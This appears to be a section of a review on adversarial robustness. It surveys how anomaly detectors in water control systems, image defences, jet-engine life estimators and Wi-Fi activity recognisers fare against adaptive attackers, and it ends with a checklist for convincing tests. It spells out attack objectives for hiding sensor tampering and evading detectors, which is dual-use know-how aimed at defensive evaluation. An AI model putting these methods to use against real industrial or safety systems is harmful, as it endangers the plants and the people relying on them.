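In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested how much secrecy helps in water systems. Their attacker interferes with the physical process and alters sensor readings to hide the interference. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal operation to reproduce all the sensor readings. It raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds a threshold.

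One attacker knows the detector and its thresholds. Another knows only the general approach and can't query the detector, because a failed attempt might set off the alarm. This second attacker intercepts normal readings, trains a network to reproduce them, and uses the network to make abnormal readings look normal.

The table gives recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged. A controller here is a small computer that collects readings from nearby sensors.

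| Attacker | Simulated network, 43 sensors | Test plant, 82 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hide the attack | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Knows the detector, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Doesn't know it, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Knows the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Doesn't know it, alters one controller's sensors but reads all | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Doesn't know it, alters and reads one controller's sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

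Keeping the detector secret made no difference in the simulated network. It helped in the test plant, but the attacker who didn't know the detector still cut recall by more than half when they could alter any sensor. About 16 hours of normal readings were enough for a successful attack on the plant. In the simulated network, the same method also hid attacks from two other types of neural network.

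Erba and colleagues' detector looks for unusual readings and doesn't measure how much a prediction depends on each channel. It also averages errors over all sensors, which can hide a problem in a few of them. An alarm that tests channels separately might do better, but the results are a reason not to rely on keeping the defence secret.

### Limiting which channels an attacker can reach

A physical limit on access, unlike a secret threshold, still works after the attacker learns how the defence operates. In the toy example, an attacker confined to channel 4 cannot evade single deletions, even if they know everything about the model and the alarm.

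Erba and colleagues found that limiting an attacker's access to sensors can help, but that an attacker may need only a few. In the simulated network, restricting the attacker who knew the detector to one controller's sensors raised recall from 0.14 to 0.34. In the test plant, altering four of the 82 sensors was enough to reduce recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

Relationships between sensors can stop simpler attacks. Replaying old readings from every sensor hid the attack completely in the simulated network. When the attacker could replay only some of the readings, the old readings didn't match the current ones from the other sensors. When the attacker controlled fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors, the detector caught more than if the attacker hadn't tried to hide the attack. The more sophisticated attacks avoided this mismatch by choosing values that fitted the rest of the system.

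The attacker may also have enough time to alter readings as they arrive. The network that made abnormal readings look normal took about 5 milliseconds per time step, while the plant's sensors reported once a second. Erba and colleagues also tried the attacks on the running plant, in a test where the attacker could alter every sensor. The detector detected four of five physical manipulations when nobody hid them, and none when the attacker altered the readings.

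The defender must also know which channels each access point controls, since a single electrode can feed many of them. Authenticating the sensors' messages would make it harder to alter readings in transit. Erba and colleagues expect that authenticating every signal would eventually prevent their attacks, though it would add costs to normal operation, and many older industrial devices don't support it. Authentication can't stop someone from using sound to disturb an accelerometer, because the sensor would send the false reading with valid authentication.

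## How have such defences fared when attackers adapt?

Most tests against adaptive attackers come from image recognition, where many defences have done far worse than their developers reported. Results from sensor studies are mixed.

### Thirteen defences for images and speech

In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it against an attacker who knew about it, but by 2020 nearly everybody did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether this had made the results reliable by attacking thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They defeated all thirteen with well-known techniques.

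The table shows accuracy under attack for six of the defences, first in the developers' tests and then in the re-test. The attacker could slightly change every pixel.

| Defence | How it works | Developers' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Switches off all but the most active hidden neurons in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
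| Error-correcting codes | Trains networks to output a code word for each class | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the predictions | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a detector for each class to reject attacked images of other classes | 55% | 37% |

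Of these defences, ME-Net is the most similar to masking a channel and filling it in from the others. Its 32% is lower than the 40% or more that the same type of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

One of the thirteen, Temporal Dependency, protects speech recognition. It transcribes the opening part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. The attacker can defeat it by aiming for both transcripts at once:

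$$L(\tilde{x}) = J(\tilde{x}, t) + J(\tilde{x}_{\text{pre}}, t_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $t$ is the phrase the attacker wants, "pre" marks the opening part, and $J$ is small when the transcript matches. This attack always fooled both the recogniser and the check. The typical change needed was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a recogniser without the check.

Temporal Dependency resembles channel deletion because it compares a prediction from the whole input with one from part of it, in this case the opening. But the attacker could alter the opening too, whereas someone who controls only one electrode can't alter the channels that remain after the defender deletes that one. The failure of Temporal Dependency therefore suggests that channel deletion might fail when an attacker controls many channels, but it is only weak evidence about attacks on a single channel.

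### Why the developers' tests were too optimistic

Some defences were tested with attacks that stopped too early. The original test of ensemble diversity used an attack with ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times from random starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, fooled the model on the last few images.

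Gradients can also mislead an attack. In k-winners-take-all, a tiny change to the image alters which neurons stay on, so the loss jumps up and down. The gradient at one point is then useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over $M = 20{,}000$ randomly shifted copies of the image,

$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_x J(\theta, x + \delta_j, y),$$

which recovers the overall slope.

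Channel masking could cause the same problem. If a repair masks the highest-scoring channel, its choice changes abruptly when another channel's score becomes the highest, and the gradient doesn't reflect that change. A standard attack might fail for this reason alone, which would make the repair look robust. A tester can get around this by attacking each possible choice of masked channel in turn.

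Attacks on defences that make random choices also need to average over those choices. ME-Net's developers ran their attack several times, but used only one random set of deleted pixels at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets at every step, the accuracy of ME-Net without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%.

In other cases the attack had the wrong goal. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores change too much. It catches standard attacks because they tend to produce images either very close to a decision boundary or unusually far past it. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose scores matched those of a clean image from another class. Detection fell from 71% to 17%, and then to zero once they also averaged over the noise.

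An attacker could use the same idea against a channel alarm. They would pick a clean window $x^*$ that the model assigns to the wrong class and minimise

$$\sum_{c} \big\| f(\tilde{x}_{-c}) - f(x^*_{-c}) \big\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the full list of class scores. If they succeeded, the model would respond to each deletion as it does for the clean window, and the alarm would have nothing unusual to detect. This requires control over enough channels to change the scores that remain after each deletion.

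### Defences that optimise at inference time

Some defences, called adaptive test-time defences, adjust the input or the model for each new image, usually by running an optimisation before the final prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The table shows seven, all tested on small photographs with the same limit on the attacker's changes. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

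| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Re-test | Without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
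| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Much of the reported robustness came from the underlying network, which in most of these cases had already been adversarially trained. Four of the nine defences made such a network less robust. Purification with a generative model raised an unprotected network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, but several adversarially trained networks in the table do much better without any added defence.

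The anti-adversary method shows that a defence can score well without making the network more robust. It slightly changes each image to make the network more confident in its existing prediction. This leaves the prediction the same, but flattens the gradients and makes the confidence scores less informative, which hinders attacks that use them. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, accuracy was the same with and without the defence.

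The way a popular testing tool, AutoAttack, handles failed attacks also inflated several results. Developers often ran it against the undefended network and then tested the defended network on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, so many of those images were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also included the altered images from failed attacks.

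### Keeping only the important neurons

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, followed Croce and colleagues' advice on testing and still found a small gain. They had noticed that successful attacks weaken the hidden neurons most important to the true class, by about a third on average, and strengthen those most important to the wrong class by about as much. Their method, IG-Defense, tries to block this shift:

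1. Before deployment, rank the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class. One way is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure the average drop in the class's score.
2. For a new image, add random noise and make a provisional prediction.
3. Run the original image through the network again, keeping only the neurons most important to the predicted class, for example 50 out of 640.

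The test of IG-Defense used nine attacks, and an image counted as a failure if any of them succeeded. Six of the attacks created the altered image using the undefended network. Across three image collections and several networks, IG-Defense improved accuracy under this test by 0.56 to 3.00 percentage points and roughly doubled the running time.

For one adversarially trained network, they also tested parts of the method separately.

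| Version | AutoAttack alone | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Noise, keeping random neurons | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Important neurons, no noise | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Important neurons and noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Keeping the important neurons without adding noise appears to help by 2.4 points, but the gain disappears under all nine attacks. An image that fools the undefended network also fools the provisional prediction, so the method keeps the neurons for the wrong class. Adding noise reverses some of those predictions. Kulkarni and Weng included attacks that average over the noise, but a better attack might still reduce the remaining 1.8 points.

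Hidden neurons are only an analogy for input channels, because a change to one electrode can affect almost every hidden neuron. IG-Defense also does nearly the opposite of a channel repair. It keeps the neurons that matter most to the predicted class, while the repair removes the channel that the prediction depends on most.

### Engine sensors

Tests on engine data show how misleading results against a fixed attack can be. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied AI agents that schedule maintenance. A neural network reads 30 cycles of sensor data from a simulated jet engine and estimates how many more cycles the engine will last. An attacker alters the readings to make a healthy engine look close to failure.

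The fixed attack adds one precomputed pattern to every window. The adaptive attacker knows each defence and its threshold, and looks for a change that stays below it. The table shows the share of healthy windows on which each attack led to an unnecessary maintenance order.

| Defence | False alarms on clean windows | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 70.2% | not applicable |
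| Adversarial training | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Alarm when the prediction is uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a window is from typical readings, allowing for how the sensors normally vary together. It caught the fixed attack every time. But the adaptive attacker evaded it on every window they tried, typically lowering the estimate by 54 cycles. Some of these shifts were too small to cause a maintenance order.

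The physics check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life can't increase and can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle. It stores recent estimates $f_i$, made $j_i$ cycles ago, and works out the lowest estimate they would lead it to expect now:

$$A = \operatorname{median}_i\,(f_i - j_i).$$

The alarm sounds if the new estimate falls more than $\tau$ below $A$. Suppose the clean estimate is $m$ above $A$ and the attacker lowers it by $\Delta$. It is then $\Delta - m$ below $A$, so the attacker avoids the alarm only if

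$$\Delta \leq m + \tau.$$

For example, if the estimates from three, two and one cycles ago were 102, 101 and 100, then $A = 99$. With a clean estimate of 99 and a threshold of 20, no attack on this window can push the estimate below 79 without setting off the alarm. Similar checks limit how far an attacker can raise the estimate to hide a failing engine. The other detectors provide no such limit, because their scores aren't tied to how quickly an engine can wear out.

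This limit applies to a single window. A patient attacker can lower the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted estimate enters the history and lowers $A$ for the next one. In an idealised version of this attack, the check caught none of the attacks before they did harm, and 63.8% of healthy windows led to unnecessary maintenance. Updating the history only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced that share to 48.0%, but updating it every 50 cycles raised it to 65.5%. An attacker who only wanted to waste people's time could set off the alarm on 96.1% of windows.

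As written, the paper's rule orders maintenance only if the estimate plus an error margin of 27.9 cycles is below 25, which would require a negative estimate. The physics check rejects negative estimates, so the paper's results presumably come from a looser rule. The comparison between defences is therefore probably more reliable than the exact rates.

The physics check doesn't use channel importance, and the attacker could alter every sensor. It also wouldn't work directly for most classifiers. An activity monitor, for example, has no similar rule about which predictions can follow one another, because a person can sit down and stand up again. If the attacker can reach many channels, a channel alarm has more in common with the Mahalanobis detector, because the attacker can search for inputs that keep the alarm's score low.

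### Wi-Fi sensing

*Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second sensor study, reports a much better result for a learned detector called NoiFi, which protects models that recognise movements from Wi-Fi signals. One of the study's datasets has 90 input channels, from three antennas with 30 frequency bands each.

NoiFi works as follows:

1. An autoencoder $A$ reconstructs the window without its noise. What it removes is the residual, $\eta = \tilde{x} - A(\tilde{x})$.
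2. NoiFi makes several copies of the residual with the values shuffled.
3. The classifier without its final layer, $F$, turns the residual and each copy $\eta^{(i)}$ into a list of features.
4. The alarm score is the average distance between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| F(\eta) - F(\eta^{(i)}) \big\|.$$

Shuffling an attacker's change destroys the structure that makes it strongly affect the classifier. Ordinary noise has little structure to destroy, so its score stays low.

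Against attacks that didn't adapt, NoiFi had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 1%, it detected most types of attack 84–100% of the time, but it detected fast gradient sign attacks on the 90-channel data only 45% of the time. Shahriar and colleagues appear to have used about 100 clean windows for each test, which is too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

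Their adaptive attacker knew the classifier, the feature layers and the scoring method. The attack maximised

$$J(\theta, x + \delta, y) - w \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| F(\delta) - F(\delta^{(i)}) \big\|,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the window and $w$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. They averaged over ten random draws, took 100 steps, and generated ten candidates for each window. From the candidates that fooled the classifier, they kept the one with the lowest alarm score.

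As $w$ increased, fewer attacks fooled the classifier, and the AUROC for detecting the rest stayed close to 1. This is encouraging, but the attack didn't target the score that NoiFi uses. It calculated the score from the true change $\delta$, while the deployed detector uses the residual $\eta$. The difference is

$$\eta - \delta = x - A(x + \delta),$$

which is zero only if the autoencoder recovers the clean window perfectly. An attacker who included the autoencoder in the calculation could look for changes that it fails to remove. Those changes would be missing from the residual, and NoiFi would never examine them. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence wherever possible, for reasons like this.

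Shahriar and colleagues tested the adaptive attack only on the 90-channel data. They also left out attacks that work without gradients, because these are too slow for live signals. One took 242 milliseconds and another took 37 seconds, compared with 80 milliseconds for projected gradient descent. But an attacker who can alter stored recordings has more time. Gradient-free attacks also help check the test, because they can succeed when a defence has made the gradients misleading.

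NoiFi resembles The Odds are Odd, since both rely on attacks being fragile under random changes. The Odds are Odd also resisted an adaptive attack by its own developers, but it failed completely when Tramèr and colleagues changed the attacker's goal. NoiFi may be stronger, but an attack through its autoencoder would test this much better.

### Detectors that use importance scores

Image studies have tested adaptive attacks on detectors that are closer to a channel alarm. *PASA* (2024) describes a detector that measures how sensitive a prediction and its attribution are. An attack that targeted both the prediction and the attribution changed the predicted label every time and took about 28 seconds per image. It made all the detectors in the comparison considerably worse at recognising the altered images. The attributions still differed somewhat from those of clean images, so PASA's detector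 remained partly effective.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes an earlier attack that also fools a classifier and its attribution map together. Feature squeezing, a separate detector that simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes, caught the basic version about as often as it caught ordinary attacks. A revised version first searches for a change that works on the simplified image. It was detected far less often, and its false attribution maps were about as convincing as before. This suggests that a second, unrelated detector gives limited protection once the attacker knows about it.

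An attacker who knows only a defence's general method may still fail to beat it. The detector in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) compares an image with a typical picture of what the network recognises in it. It still worked well when the attacker knew this strategy but not the model. When the attacker had full access to the model and the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded but the weaker fast gradient sign method did not, so testing with only the weaker attack would have made the detector look more robust than it was.

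Jha and colleagues tested their pixel-masking detector with standard attacks such as projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner. They argue that researchers should judge new attacks by whether the altered images also survive masking. *ML-LOO* (2019), which also detects attacks from attributions, suggests that attributions may be fragile because the model is. If so, an input on which the model is stable could produce normal-looking attributions under several methods at once.

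There is less evidence for sensor channels. Kurniawan and colleagues' attacker didn't try to avoid their device-by-device alarm. Wang and colleagues' attack targeted other explanation methods for time series, and Erba and colleagues' attacks targeted reconstruction error. None of these studies shows how well a channel-importance alarm works against an attacker who optimises against it.

### What a convincing test contains

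In a test of such a defence, the attacker should know everything about it, including the threshold, the values used to fill masked channels and any autoencoder, and should optimise against the score the deployed system computes. The test should report how often the attack causes a wrong prediction without an alarm, because neither the classifier's accuracy nor the AUROC alone shows this.

The test should cover attackers who control one channel, two channels and more, up to the whole input. It should also count the whole electrodes and devices they control, since one electrode can affect many channels. Testing attacks on randomly chosen channels isn't enough, because Feng and colleagues found that attacks on well-chosen channels do far more damage.

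When the attacker alters only one channel and the alarm sounds whenever a single deletion changes the prediction, the attack can succeed only on windows where the model is wrong without the altered channel. The defender can measure the share of such windows on clean recordings. If the attack succeeds more often than this, the defence has a bug. If it succeeds much less often, the attack may be too weak, although the limits on the attacker's changes could also explain the gap. With several altered channels there is no such simple limit, so the tester should increase the number of attack steps until the results stop changing. The tester can also remove the limit on the size of the changes, since an attacker with full control of the input should then always succeed.

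The test should include attacks of different kinds, each started from several random points, and count the defence as failing on a window if any attack succeeds. Three attacks that each succeed on 20% of windows could together succeed on up to 60%. If the defence makes random choices, the attack should average over them at every step.

Testers should also run the same attacks on the undefended model, then try the resulting inputs on the defended one, including those that failed to fool the undefended model. This would show whether the defence adds to the robustness the model already had. It would also help to compare the defence with adversarial training and with a version that masks random channels.

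Finally, the test should report the defence's false alarms, accuracy after any repair, and delay on clean data. If one run of an 18-channel seizure detector takes 10 milliseconds, deleting each channel in turn takes about 0.2 seconds and double masking takes up to 1.7 seconds. The slowest defence that Croce and colleagues tested would need 5.2 seconds, longer than the four-second window it would be checking.
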